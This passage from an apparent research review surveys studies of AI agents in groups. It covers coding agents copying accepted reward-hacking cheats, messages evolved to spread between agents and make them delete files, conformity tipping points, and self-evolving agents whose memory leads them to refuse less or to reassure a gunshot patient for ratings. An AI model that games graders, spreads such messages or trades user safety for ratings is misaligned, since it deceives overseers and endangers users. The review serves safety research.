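Every OpenAI model Vaid tested, along with two small open models, cheated more when shown a cheat that had been accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when shown an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found almost the opposite ranking of the two companies' models. They trained small open models to exploit a weak grader, then gave 14 other models the code that passed as examples. The examples came from different problems than the one the new agent had to solve. The researchers counted code as cheating only if it contained a known exploit, passed the weak grader and failed a stricter one.

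The table shows how often, as a percentage, agents cheated after reading ten examples from a Qwen model. The second column covers only problems where the first attempt failed, and counts any cheating in up to eight further attempts.

| Model | First attempt | After test feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9 | 17.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4 | 44.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5 | 80.6 |
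| GPT-5.5 | 0.4 | 24.9 |

A difference in instructions may explain why the two studies' results differ. Vaid's agents all had an explicit rule against cheating, while the agents that Hu and colleagues tested had none and read that each example had "PASSED the automated grader". A model that reliably follows written rules, but doesn't avoid cheating unless told to, could do well in Vaid's study and badly in Hu and colleagues' study.

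The studies also tested different model versions, and no model had the chance to copy a teammate in both. The rate of cheating on first attempts fell from 85% for Opus 4.7 to 17% for Opus 5, so Opus 5.5 may simply behave better than its predecessors. Feedback also matters, and Vaid's agents could run the tests and see their honest code fail. In the other study, GPT-5.5 almost never cheated on its first attempt, but after receiving test results it cheated on a quarter of the problems it had failed.

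Hu and colleagues add that models with a low rate may struggle to recognise or carry out a cheat rather than refuse to use it. That could be true of some of their models, but it is harder to argue for Opus 5.5, which identified the faulty test every time. The form of the cheat also mattered. Opus 4.7 copied the Qwen model's cheats, which looked like ordinary testing code, far more often than a Gemma model's, which looked unrelated to the task (85% against 19%). Testing the same models in both set-ups, with and without the rule, would show how much each difference contributes.

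### When honest work can also pass

Honest code can never be accepted in Vaid's problems, which puts honest agents at an unusual disadvantage. In ordinary work, correct solutions also enter the record and compete with cheats for attention. Hu and colleagues derive a condition under which cheats spread despite this competition.

Let x be the share of cheats among the passing solutions that agents share, and let each agent read k of those solutions. An agent cheats with probability θ if it has read exactly one cheat, and passes honestly with probability u if it has read none. When x is small, an agent reads a cheat with probability of about kx. About kxθ of attempts are then new cheats, while about u are honest passes, so the next share of cheats is roughly

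(kθ/u) × x.

Cheating that starts small spreads if kθ/u is greater than 1 and dies out if it is less than 1. Suppose each agent reads five solutions (k = 5) and cheats 10% of the time after reading one cheat (θ = 0.1). If agents solve 80% of problems honestly (u = 0.8), the factor is 0.625 and cheating dies out. On harder problems, where the same agents solve only 40% honestly, the factor is 1.25 and cheating spreads.

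Chains of agents mostly followed this pattern. Each agent read passing code from the agent before it, and only the first read code from the trained cheater. On the full set of problems, honest solutions generally diluted the cheats. On problems that a model solved alone at most half the time, cheating persisted in several chains after the original cheater had left, and in some chains running on Gemini 3.1 Pro it increased. Code comments justifying the cheat also became more common and more persuasive along those chains. Ten examples of code from the sixth Gemini agent led 83% of new Gemini 3.1 Pro agents to cheat, compared with 15% for ten examples from the original Gemma cheater.

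Honest competition also reduced cheating when one agent combined the work of four coders. The combined solution almost never contained a cheat if at least one honest coder's solution had passed the weak grader. When no honest solution had passed, cheats often remained in the combined solution with some models.

Reviewing the code reduced cheating here too. Every model tested cheated less when it had to check whether its own code really solved the problem, but most still cheated sometimes. Separate AI reviewers blocked most cheats but also rejected some genuine solutions. Most reviewers were more likely to approve a cheat when told that the code had passed the weak grader, so a misleading pass can influence the reviewer as well as the next author.

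Neither study shows how often a first cheat would arise and spread in normal use. Hu and colleagues trained agents to cheat, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, though cheating began without a planted cheat in the opening rounds of the team experiment. Vaid's tasks were all programming problems with one faulty test, and about 80% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. Vaid mentions a case study by Paglieri and colleagues (2026) in which agents reported a cheat to their group but had no tools to stop it spreading.

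In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) gave twelve models another kind of task, recommending suppliers for a company. An environmental regulation covered the purchase, but certified suppliers cost nearly twice as much as the others. When the prompt described weak enforcement and a small fine, Grok 4.1 Fast chose a certified supplier 8% of the time. After news that another company had paid a fine, it chose one 92% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash's rate rose from 12% to 80%. News that another company had escaped an audit significantly lowered compliance in only two of the twelve models.

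Bad examples therefore had a weaker effect than in Vaid's experiments. One reason may be that escaping an audit is different from receiving approval. The agents also didn't need to learn a method from a peer, since any of them could already pick the cheapest supplier. However, they only read about what happened to a peer and never saw its work, so the experiment tests something closer to deterrence than imitation.

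In *Emergence World* (2026), a long simulation of agents living together, the most law-abiding agents behaved much the same when mixed with other models. Claude agents committed no explicit rule violations in an all-Claude world, and in the mixed world violations made up only 0.04% of their actions. Two Gemini agents committed 216 of the mixed world's 237 violations. These counts exclude lies told in conversation, which occurred even in the all-Claude world.

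### Ideas that ask to be passed on

The cheats in these coding experiments could spread without any agent trying to persuade another. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied messages designed to make an agent adopt an idea and pass it to others. They used a language model to write and revise the messages over many generations, keeping those that spread best.

In the first setting, six agents worked on a coding project. One of them began with the idea in its instructions and could only send messages. The researchers counted another agent as infected if its final notes clearly promoted the idea. Concern for whales and for the welfare of AI systems spread more easily than harmful ideas. The belief that AI should dominate people spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model, but not among those running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet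 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Ideas spread much less when the first agent could contact only one other agent.

In the second setting, agents met in pairs and lost their context after each meeting, so ideas could carry over only through their files. Some messages lasted for ten meetings. Others kept spreading while their content drifted. For example, a message about AI rights lost its demand for rights and became an invitation to treat the next agent as real. Messages with instructions to copy the text word for word changed less.

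When a message asked agents to perform an action, such as posting an advertisement or deleting files, its spread depended heavily on where they saved it. Most infected agents saved the message in a file that the software loaded into their instructions at the start of every session, and these agents infected the next agent 55% of the time. Agents that saved it in another file infected the next agent only 17% of the time, mostly because they never tried to pass it on.

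More capable models were not always safer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 removed the message from its own instructions and warned the other agent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro also resisted strongly. But GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Agents with other tasks spread the messages less, often because those tasks diverted them from doing so.

The researchers also looked for such messages on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They found about 2,000 posts that seemed to be attempts, but no clear case of an idea spreading repeatedly from agent to agent. In the most prominent case, seven accounts wrote most of the posts, and activity declined soon after they stopped.

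A short warning completely stopped the action messages in the paired meetings. It described self-spreading ideas and told agents not to comply if someone asked them to do something and pass it on. Papadopoulos and colleagues then tried to evolve messages that could defeat the warning, using agents that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. After more than 150 attempts, no message had spread beyond the first agent it reached.

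Such a warning would probably do much less against the cheating in Vaid's experiments. Those agents already had a rule against the cheat, yet most of the OpenAI models' agents broke it after seeing an accepted example. The messages that spread best in *Mind Viruses* relied on an explicit request to pass them on, which a warned agent could recognise. A teammate's cheat was just working code that other agents could imitate, with no such request in it.

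## Simulated populations and their tipping points

Agents in the cheating experiments did real programming work, which makes it hard to calculate in advance how far a cheat will spread. Other researchers have given populations of agents a much simpler task, such as choosing between two words, and had them repeat it many times. Because each step is so simple, the researchers can measure how one agent responds to its peers and use that to calculate what a large group will do. These studies explain how a group can get stuck on an option that it would have rejected if it had started evenly split.

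### Fifty agents and two opinions

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues mostly used groups of 50 agents running on the same model. Each agent starts with one of two opinions, for example "renewable energy" or "fossil fuels". The software picks an agent at random, shows it a shuffled list of the other 49 agents' opinions, and asks it to choose which opinion to support. The answer replaces the agent's old opinion, and the process repeats. Agents give no reasons and have no memory of earlier rounds, including their own choices. The researchers tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, mostly political, with a few like "coffee" and "tea".

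One pair of opinions was "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Groups of 50 agents running on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, always moved to self-identification if they started evenly divided. When 35 agents started with biological sex classification, some groups ended up with that opinion and others with self-identification. When 45 started with it, nearly every group stayed there. With "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", Gemma groups always ended up favoring renewable energy, regardless of the starting split.

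### Conformity against bias

Call the two opinions A and B. The collective opinion is

m = (number supporting A − number supporting B) / N,

where N is the number of agents. It runs from −1, when everyone supports B, to 1, when everyone supports A. De Marzo and colleagues measured how often an agent chose A at different values of m, and for almost all models and pairs the results fitted

P(m) = (1 + tanh[b(m + h)]) / 2.

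Here tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The bias h measures the agent's own preference. An agent is equally likely to choose either opinion when m = −h, so a 60% majority for B cancels a bias of 0.2 towards A.

The conformity strength b measures how sharply the agent responds to its peers. When the peers are nearly evenly split, an unbiased agent with b = 1 chooses A about as often as they do, as if it copied one of them at random. If b is greater than 1, the agent exaggerates a small lead. In the neutral model of debate, by contrast, agents move towards a majority in proportion to its size.

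Suppose 50 agents advise families like the daughter's, and each sees what the others recommend. Option A is to correct the mother only if she presses, and option B is to correct her every time. The table shows the percentage chance that the next agent recommends A when b is 2.

| Peers recommending A | Next agent, bias of 0.2 towards A | Next agent, bias of 0.3 towards A |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 12 |
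| 20 | 17 | 23 |
| 30 | 31 | 40 |
| 50 | 69 | 77 |

With a bias of 0.3, the next agent's probability of recommending A is always higher than the share of its peers who recommend it, so support for A grows from any of these starting points. With a bias of 0.2, support grows if it starts at 30% but shrinks if it starts at 20%. The two biases have similar effects when the group is evenly split, but the group can get stuck on B only with the weaker one.

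### The boundary

A group settles when further updates leave its collective opinion unchanged on average. An agent that chooses A with probability P contributes 2P − 1 to the expected opinion, so the settled values satisfy

m = tanh[b(m + h)].

The left side is a straight line when plotted against m, and the right side is an S-shaped curve. When the bias is small and b is above 1, they cross three times. The outer two crossings are stable, one with most agents supporting A and the other with most supporting B. The middle crossing is the tipping point between them.

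As the bias towards A grows, the curve shifts until it only just touches the line on B's side. Beyond that, the stable state on B's side disappears. The line has a slope of 1, and at a settled value the curve has a slope of b(1 − m²). Setting the slopes equal gives m = −s, where

s = √(1 − 1/b).

Putting this value back into the equation for settled opinions gives the boundary

|h| = s − artanh(s)/b,

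where artanh is the inverse of tanh. A group can get stuck against its own bias if the bias is smaller than this. If b is 1 or less, the curve is never steeper than the line, and a group can't get stuck at all.

For b = 2, s is 0.707 and artanh(s) is 0.881, so the limit is 0.707 − 0.441, or about 0.27. A bias of 0.2 is below the limit, so the group can get stuck with about 94% of its agents recommending B. It returns to A only if that share falls below about 71%. A bias of 0.3 is above the limit, so the group always returns to A.

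The boundary is exact only for very large groups, because in a smaller group a run of chance choices can push it past the turning point. A standard approximation suggests that 50 agents with b = 2 and a bias of 0.2 would stay stuck for roughly a hundred rounds on average, with each agent updating once per round. For 500 agents, the average would be billions of rounds.

### How many pairs can get stuck

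More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell inside the unstable region for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for a small Gemini 2.5 model, and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. Smaller models, such as Llama 3.1 8B, generally had fewer pairs in the region. They also conformed less than larger models in all three families compared, but the difference was large only for Qwen2.5.

These shares are rough. Several pairs cover nearly the same topic, and at least three are about gun control, so they aren't 100 independent tests. De Marzo and colleagues also tried five versions of the prompt. The S-shaped curve appeared with all of them, but changing the wording could move a pair across the boundary.

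To check the boundary, the researchers took 20 pairs per model and started groups with 95% of agents on the side the model disfavoured. Groups inside the boundary tended to stay there, and groups outside it tended to return. These simulations mainly confirm that the formula fits the measured curve well. The agents have no memory and choose based only on the list in front of them, so the curve already determines how the group will behave.

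### How a temporary minority can leave a lasting change

De Marzo and colleagues also added agents that never changed their opinion. Suppose there are z fixed supporters of B for every ordinary agent. The ordinary agents then respond to a collective opinion of

(m − z) / (1 + z)

instead of m. In the example with b = 2 and a bias of 0.2, a group that agrees on A tips over to B when z reaches about 0.40, which means 20 fixed agents alongside 50 ordinary ones.

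If the 20 fixed agents then leave, the ordinary agents still see one another's recommendations, and almost all of these are now for B. Support for B settles at about 94%, and the group would recover only if support fell below 71%. The group therefore stays with B, even though no agent is fixed on B any more and none remembers the agents that were. Physicists call this dependence on past conditions hysteresis. A familiar example is a magnet that stays magnetised after the outside field has gone, and the formula for P(m) comes from a model of magnets.

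In an experiment with Gemma on the opinion pair about gender and sex, 35 agents with fixed opinions moved 50 ordinary agents to the other opinion, and the group stayed there after the fixed agents left. For the pair about renewable and non-renewable energy, 225 fixed agents produced only a temporary shift. The fixed agents in the first case were 41% of the population, although the researchers warn about "small numbers of adversarial agents". They report that fewer than 10% were enough in some cases, for pairs deep inside the unstable region.

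They also raised and lowered the number of fixed agents in steps, and the group switched at different points on the way up and on the way down. Some of this gap may be a delay in the agents' response, because the software made only 50 updates at each step. If each update involved a single agent, as elsewhere in the paper, an agent updated only about once before the number changed again. The experiment in which the fixed agents left is better evidence of a lasting change.

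The same formula suggests that undoing the damage can be much easier than causing it. In the example, two or three fixed agents recommending A would be enough to return the 50 ordinary agents to A, because the ordinary agents are biased toward it. But someone would first have to notice that the group had changed.

An attacker might not need many agents. Ordinary agents respond to the opinions they see, so a few accounts that post constantly could sway them by looking like a majority. A single prompt with an invented list of peers would have the same effect on one agent.

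### What "misalignment" means here

De Marzo and colleagues call a group misaligned when it settles on the opposite opinion from the one it would reach if it started evenly split. For example, a group that usually prefers coffee but gets stuck on tea is misaligned. This definition doesn't depend on whether the group's default opinion is good.

In the example about the daughter, the default was the better advice, so getting stuck on B did harm. If the model had been biased towards correcting the mother every time, a group stuck on the gentler reply would be "misaligned" even though it gave better advice. Many of the political pairs, such as "capitalism" and "socialism", have no agreed right answer.

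The researchers conclude that "individually aligned" agents can become collectively misaligned. But they estimated each model's bias from its choices among peers, so the experiment didn't establish that the agents had good values when alone. The experiment does show that a group's choice can depend on its history. A test that always starts from an even split could therefore miss a stable state in which the group behaves differently, which would be a safety problem whenever the group's default is the safe option.

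### Conventions that nobody chose

De Marzo's agents see the whole group, whereas agents in a naming game meet in pairs and remember only their own encounters. Researchers have long used such games to study how people come to share a word without anyone deciding on it. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly paired two of 24 agents at random and had each choose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt included its last five encounters and the goal of maximising its own points, but did not mention a wider group.

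Every group settled on a single letter, within about 15 rounds for three of the four models. Some letters won much more often than others, even with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2, which showed no clear preference when they chose with an empty memory.

The researchers traced the cause in a simpler game with only the letters Q and M. Agents running on Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time in their first encounter, 48.7% in their second and 56.3% in their third. After one match they almost always kept their letter, and after one mismatch they almost always switched to their partner's. Agents treated the two letters differently mainly after two mismatches in a row. An agent that had tried M and then Q went back to M 85% of the time, while one that had tried Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. M then appeared in more successful encounters, which increased its lead.

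Ashery and colleagues describe this as collective bias without individual bias. That is accurate for agents with empty memories, but the uneven response to two mismatches is a property of the individual model. A developer could find it without running a population, by giving a single agent invented histories and comparing its answers, but would miss it by testing only the agent's first answer.

They also measured what share of a group had to be fixed agents to overturn an established letter. It ranged from 2%, about one agent in a group of 48, to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had adopted. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the less favoured letter without any fixed agents. An experiment with people had found a threshold of about 25%, but no single threshold like that applies to language models.

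### Chance in small groups, bias in large ones

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) extended the naming game to far larger groups. With two words and a memory of five encounters, an agent can have 1,365 histories. They measured how likely each of four models was to choose each word after every history, then ran simulations using those probabilities. Direct tests with the models gave closely matching results.

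They used eleven pairs of words associated with stereotypes, such as "her" and "his". Interaction sometimes strengthened or reversed a preference that single agents already had, and sometimes created one where they had none. Groups running on Phi-4 and on a Qwen model tended to settle on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama groups tended to settle on "his", although single agents of all four models had nearly the same initial preference.

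Larger groups were more predictable. GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" 60% of the time in groups of 3, 72% in groups of 10 and 98% in groups of 100, and were practically certain to in groups of 1,000. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Size could also change which word a group preferred. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay", so a test with five agents would have been misleading about larger groups.

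The words were only labels in this game, so a group that settles on "African" hasn't expressed a view about people. Flint and colleagues use the term "collective misalignment" to mean a gap between individual and group preferences, not a conflict with human values.

Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, explains the effect of size with a simpler model. In each step one agent says a word and another moves its own belief part of the way towards it. Let a be how far the listener moves, as a fraction between 0 and 1, and let g be a slight tilt in what speakers say. The favoured word then wins with a probability of roughly

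1 / (1 + e^(−Ng/a)).

If a is 0.2 and g is 0.01, the favoured word wins about 60% of the time in a group of 8 and 99% of the time in a group of 100. One message has little effect on the average belief of a large group, so the chance effects of early messages tend to cancel out, while the tilt always pushes in the same direction. In Tanaka's experiments with GPT-4o, groups of 8 settled on either "Dog" or "Cat", while groups of 800 always settled on "Cat". The formula is only a guide, and the GPT-4o groups in Flint's game became predictable more slowly than it suggests.

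Groups in this model tend to reach agreement even without any bias, because one agent's random choice becomes the next agent's evidence. Agreement alone therefore doesn't show that agents have pooled information or reasoned well. It may result from luck in a small group or from a slight, unnoticed bias in a large one.

Mistakes can also last longer in larger groups. In the conformity model, chance has less influence on a large group, so one that starts evenly divided almost always follows its bias, while one that starts with a lopsided majority can stay stuck for an extremely long time. When a group has two stable states, its starting position therefore matters more as the group grows.

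An earlier study suggested that large groups might fail to agree at all. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) used the same kind of list with arbitrary options and no bias term. When everyone else agrees, an agent still dissents with a probability of about e^(−2b). A group of N agents therefore averages less than one dissenter only if b is above (ln N)/2, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, b fell as the list of peers grew. The researchers estimated that full agreement became impractical above about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo.

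The 2026 study found no such decline in the three newer models it tested in groups of 20 to 500 agents. Conformity stayed level or rose slightly, and bias tended to fall, which would put more pairs inside the unstable region. The older size limits therefore can't be relied on to stop newer agents from agreeing on something harmful.

### Who meets whom

Most real agents interact with only some of the others. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) placed agents with Flint's stored probabilities on networks where each agent could meet only its neighbours. For populations of 10,000 agents, the table gives the median percentage that had to be fixed to overturn an established word.

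| Position of the fixed agents | Network with large hubs | More even network |
|---|---|---|
| Best-connected positions | 2.6 | 6.4 |
| Random positions | 16.0 | 12.8 |
| Least-connected positions | 34.9 | 15.4 |

A few stubborn agents in the busiest positions can therefore have as much effect as many more elsewhere. An agent that reviews everybody's work, or a shared record that everybody reads, might have similar influence. When the stubborn agents were placed at random, most models were easier to tip on a network than in a population where anyone could meet anyone, but Llama's preferred words were harder to overturn on a network.

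The network occasionally changed the outcome. GPT-4o groups choosing between "tall" and "short" settled on "tall" at least 99.5% of the time when any agent could meet any other. When each agent had only four neighbours, they settled on "short" at least 94.5% of the time. Llama groups choosing between "young" and "old" never agreed in the fully connected population but always did with four fixed neighbours. When the researchers kept reshuffling the neighbours, agreement disappeared again, so it must have required repeated contact between the same agents. A test of a model in one network may therefore not predict its behaviour in another.

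### What a choice between two words can show

These experiments give good evidence that small, regular responses to peers can add up to large and lasting differences between groups. They provide much less evidence about how agents would handle a real disagreement.

De Marzo's agents never exchange arguments, so nobody knows whether one good reason would get a stuck group to change its choice. An agent told that the mother hears of the death as fresh news each evening might abandon option B even if 49 peers recommended it. In at least one test of the naming game, Flint and colleagues came closer to conversation by letting agents add a short justification to each choice. Larger groups still became more predictable, but the researchers couldn't test as many group sizes, and justifying the choice of a word involves little argument.

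An agent is probably easier to sway when it can't see its previous opinion. In the moral experiments, GPT-4o strongly favoured positions presented as its own, so agents that could see their earlier choices might resist a temporary minority better, but they might also be harder to bring back once they had changed their minds. The conformity formula would need a term for this attachment before anyone could use it to predict a debate.

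The list itself may cause part of the effect. The prompt repeats the same two phrases dozens of times and gives the agent no question to think about. Hu and Qu found that small models follow repeated answers even when the prompt doesn't attribute them to anyone, so b may partly measure a response to repetition. De Marzo and colleagues also turned off or minimised step-by-step reasoning in the models that offered it. With only two options, the agent can't give the answer that a thoughtful adviser might, such as asking the carers what they already do.

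De Marzo is similarly cautious about the earlier coordination study, according to *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026). De Marzo thinks the study found "a basic ingredient" of cooperation but didn't show that agents can yet cooperate on complicated jobs.

Most of the populations also consist of copies of one model. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) combined models from seven families in naming games, and the groups adopted the stronger model's word. The paper's explanation is that larger models more consistently repeat the majority view in their memory. If that also happens outside such games, one capable model's habits could spread through a mixed team on questions where it has no better information than the others.

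*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) asks whether any of these regularities is a social norm. To count as one, a regularity must be something agents can reward or penalise one another for following, and similar groups must have been able to settle on something else. An agent that conforms to a list of answers fails the first requirement, because the list can't react to what the agent does. The naming game meets both requirements until the group is so large that every run ends with the same word, because the group then couldn't have settled on a different one.

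They also point out that the experimenters gave the agents their reason to agree by awarding points for matching. An agent that buys supplies for a company might be told to "get a good deal" while its training inclines it to help the seller's agent, and nobody assigns points to either aim. The naming game's results can't be used to predict which habits a population of such agents would develop, because they depend on a scoring rule that those agents wouldn't have.

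## Loops in which agents change their memory or weights

The simulated agents could get stuck on an opinion, but the models behind them never changed. Other systems save what agents produce and use it to change how the agents work later. Developers often call such agents self-evolving.

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's self-modification into five steps. The agent does a task, receives feedback and drafts possible changes to itself. A selection rule then picks one change or none, and software writes any chosen change into the agent's memory, tools, workflow or weights.

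Suppose an agent advises the daughter to say that her husband is on his way, and she gives the reply five stars because the evening passes quietly. The agent drafts a note that reassuring replies earn the best ratings, and the software keeps the note because ratings have gone up. A month later a son asks whether his father can skip his heart tablets. The agent retrieves the note and reassures him, even though nobody wrote a harmful instruction at any step. Chen and colleagues make the general point that an update that was useful in one setting isn't thereby safe in others. In Vaid's experiments, cheating carried over mainly while the conversation stayed in context, but a saved change can affect later conversations too.

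### Safety before and after, by pathway

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested agents that changed their weights, memory, tools or workflow (the sequence of steps a system runs for each task). They call such changes "misevolution" when they are harmful. The table shows results for the types of change where they measured safety both before and after. Every row except the third gives the percentage of 160 requests for malicious code that the agent refused.

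| What changed | Model or agent | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 31.3 | 0.6 |
| Weights | Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 32.5 | 5.0 |
| Weights | SEAgent, which operates a computer (unsafe tasks completed) | 39.5 | 55.3 |
| Memory | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 99.4 | 54.4 |
| Memory | Qwen2.5-72B | 46.3 | 11.9 |
| Workflow | Qwen2.5-72B | 36.3 | 5.6 |

The same loops improved the agents' abilities. The smaller Coder model's score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 54.0% to 72.6%, and the 480-billion-parameter model fixed 60% of 50 software faults instead of 46%. The new workflow raised accuracy on short programming tasks from 81.6% to 93.3%.

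The two Coder models learned through Absolute Zero, in which a model sets itself coding tasks and trains on its attempts to solve them. An outside program checks the answers and so corrects the model on code, but nothing in the loop rewards refusing a harmful request. On HarmBench, a more varied set of 400 harmful requests, the share of safe answers fell by 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points in the four models tested. Two of the four had only been pretrained, so they had no safety training for the loop to erase.

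SEAgent trained on tasks that grew harder as it improved. Before training, it refused to insert a horrifying picture into an ordinary video to frighten people on social media, but afterwards it opened the editing software and started the task. Its rate of unsafe behaviour rose from 18% to 71% with phishing websites but fell from 44% to 13% with CAPTCHA tests.

The workflow loop started with a single step that wrote an answer. After 20 iterations, the system wrote three answers independently and had the model choose among them. For malicious requests, the model tended to choose the most detailed answer, even though this selection step looks harmless and resembles a vote. In one case, it preferred code that contacted an attacker's server to code that only printed messages.

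Whether Qwen2.5-72B was more vulnerable to the workflow change or to memory depends on the measure. Successful attacks rose by 29 points with the workflow change and 22 with memory, but refusals fell by 31 points with the workflow change and 34 with memory. Shao and colleagues conclude that the model was more vulnerable to the workflow change, which only the attack figures support.

The researchers didn't measure the safety of the agents' tool use before the loop. Eight models each handled 25 pairs of tasks, building a tool in the first and often reusing it in the second, where a carelessly built tool could do damage. On average, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. When the researchers hid malicious code in popular software projects, the best of six models refused to turn them into tools only 7.3% of the time. These weaknesses are serious, but the agents may have had them from the start,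 so the results don't show that the loop made the agents less safe.

Memory can also lead an agent to pursue ratings at the user's expense. The researchers wrote 40 cases in which records linked high satisfaction to a poor choice. In one, the records showed that patients disliked being sent to hospital, and a new patient reported a gunshot wound. Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing, while Claude Sonnet 4 told the patient to call an ambulance. In one run, Gemini 2.5 Pro acted unsafely in 39 of the 40 cases and GPT-5 in 14. No model acted unsafely without the records. Because the researchers designed the records to be misleading, the rates don't measure how often a working agent would build up such a memory by itself.

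In a simulated refund service, a memory-based agent's answers to ten test questions stayed stable for many rounds, then became much less safe at round 60. According to the logs, the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. A single event can therefore change a memory-based agent abruptly, whereas safety in the Absolute Zero models declined gradually over 200 training steps.

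### How harmless experience lowers refusals

The training data in Absolute Zero contained no harmful material. Shao and colleagues also trained the smaller Coder model to imitate the correct solutions from its own self-play, without the reward-driven training. This lowered its share of safe answers on HarmBench from 70.5% to 52.3%, while the original method lowered it to 63.5%. They suspect that pressure to perform the task is the main cause. The result does show that the model can become less safe without the loop's reward system.

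*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect with memory alone. Agents completed ordinary web tasks and saved short lessons from them. They then received harmful requests, along with the three most relevant lessons. To check whether longer prompts were the cause, the researchers replaced the lessons with extra instructions of the same length. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests the agents carried out.

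| Model | No lessons | With lessons | Extra instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The extra text made little difference, so the content of the lessons must have caused most of the rise. Retrieving more lessons made GPT-4o less safe, even though each lesson was harmless. The lessons describe how to get things done, and an agent that reads several of them before a harmful request seems more likely to carry it out.

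Part of the rise occurred because agents became more capable, rather than more willing. The researchers read through cases that had turned unsafe in a simulated household and found that 18% to 39%, depending on the model, had done so mainly because the lessons fixed the agent's formatting. Before the lessons, those agents had apparently been willing to carry out the request but had failed to produce a valid command.

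### Drift in one agent and imitation among several

An agent can change because of its own rewards or because it sees what its peers do. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) studied each cause in a separate experiment. In both experiments, the agents read a record of earlier rounds and their rewards, and their weights stayed fixed during the loop.

In the first experiment, an agent could solve a problem by writing code, which lost it 0.7 points, or by reasoning alone, which lost it 0.2. It solved up to five easy problems, where code was unnecessary, and then one of 157 hard problems. The researchers also trained two versions of Qwen3-4B to use code, one on pairs of good and bad answers and the other with rewards. The figures are percentages on the hard problems.

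| Model | Used code: no easy problems first | After five | Correct: no easy problems first | After five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6 | 47.1 | 32.5 | 25.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2 | 24.8 | 54.8 | 50.3 |
| Trained with answer pairs | 59.2 | 28.7 | 62.4 | 49.0 |
| Trained with rewards | 57.3 | 17.2 | 59.2 | 45.2 |

The trained versions lost 13 or 14 points of accuracy and most of their advantage in using code. The untrained Qwen model lost 4.5 points, or only seven problems, which could be due to chance.

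It is less clear whether the agents strayed from their instructions. Han and colleagues describe a reward of 5 points for solving a hard problem, but their example prompt, which contains a hard problem, sets the reward at 1.2. Using code lowers an agent's score by half a point relative to reasoning. Code is therefore worth using only if it raises the chance of a right answer by at least 10 percentage points when the reward is 5, or 42 when it is 1.2. An agent that believed the prompt might have been right to stop using code.

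The second experiment used groups of eight Qwen3-8B agents. In each of three rounds, they chose whether to "collude", and then saw everyone's choices and the result. When success required four colluders, untrained agents at first chose to collude in 43 of 56 decisions (76.8%), compared with 32 (57.1%) and 20 (35.7%) for two sets of agents trained not to. Collusion then spread, even among trained agents, when success required two or four colluders. When it required six or eight, early failures drove collusion down, often close to zero. In one group of trained agents, the number of colluders rose from five to seven to eight.

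The name "collusion" is misleading. In the prompts, agents chose whether to invest in a shared public pool, and if enough of them did, everyone's money grew by 20% and nobody lost anything. In most settings people would call this cooperation. The experiment shows that agents can abandon a trained habit after seeing a group succeed, but it doesn't fully isolate imitation, because agents saw the payoffs as well as their peers' choices. Imitation is plausible because agents that kept their money shared the gain, so the last ones to join earned nothing extra by joining. However, some may have joined just to make sure that enough agents invested.

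A third set-up divided eight agents into two camps that bargained over a number, such as the night-time noise limit in decibels. Agents in a small minority more often stopped pushing for their own side. But they had also been told to maximise their reward, and an outnumbered agent usually lost points by holding out. Training worked well in this set-up. The trained Qwen model rarely abandoned its side over six rounds, while the untrained model and GPT-4.1-mini did so increasingly often.

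### Newer assistants that rewrite themselves

In *SEABENCH*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) tested Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.6 Luna as personal assistants with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. Each assistant first did a series of ordinary tasks and could respond to feedback by rewriting its standing instructions, how it handled memory, or its tools. The researchers then froze these changes and gave the assistant new tasks that it could complete safely. An unchanged copy did the same new tasks.

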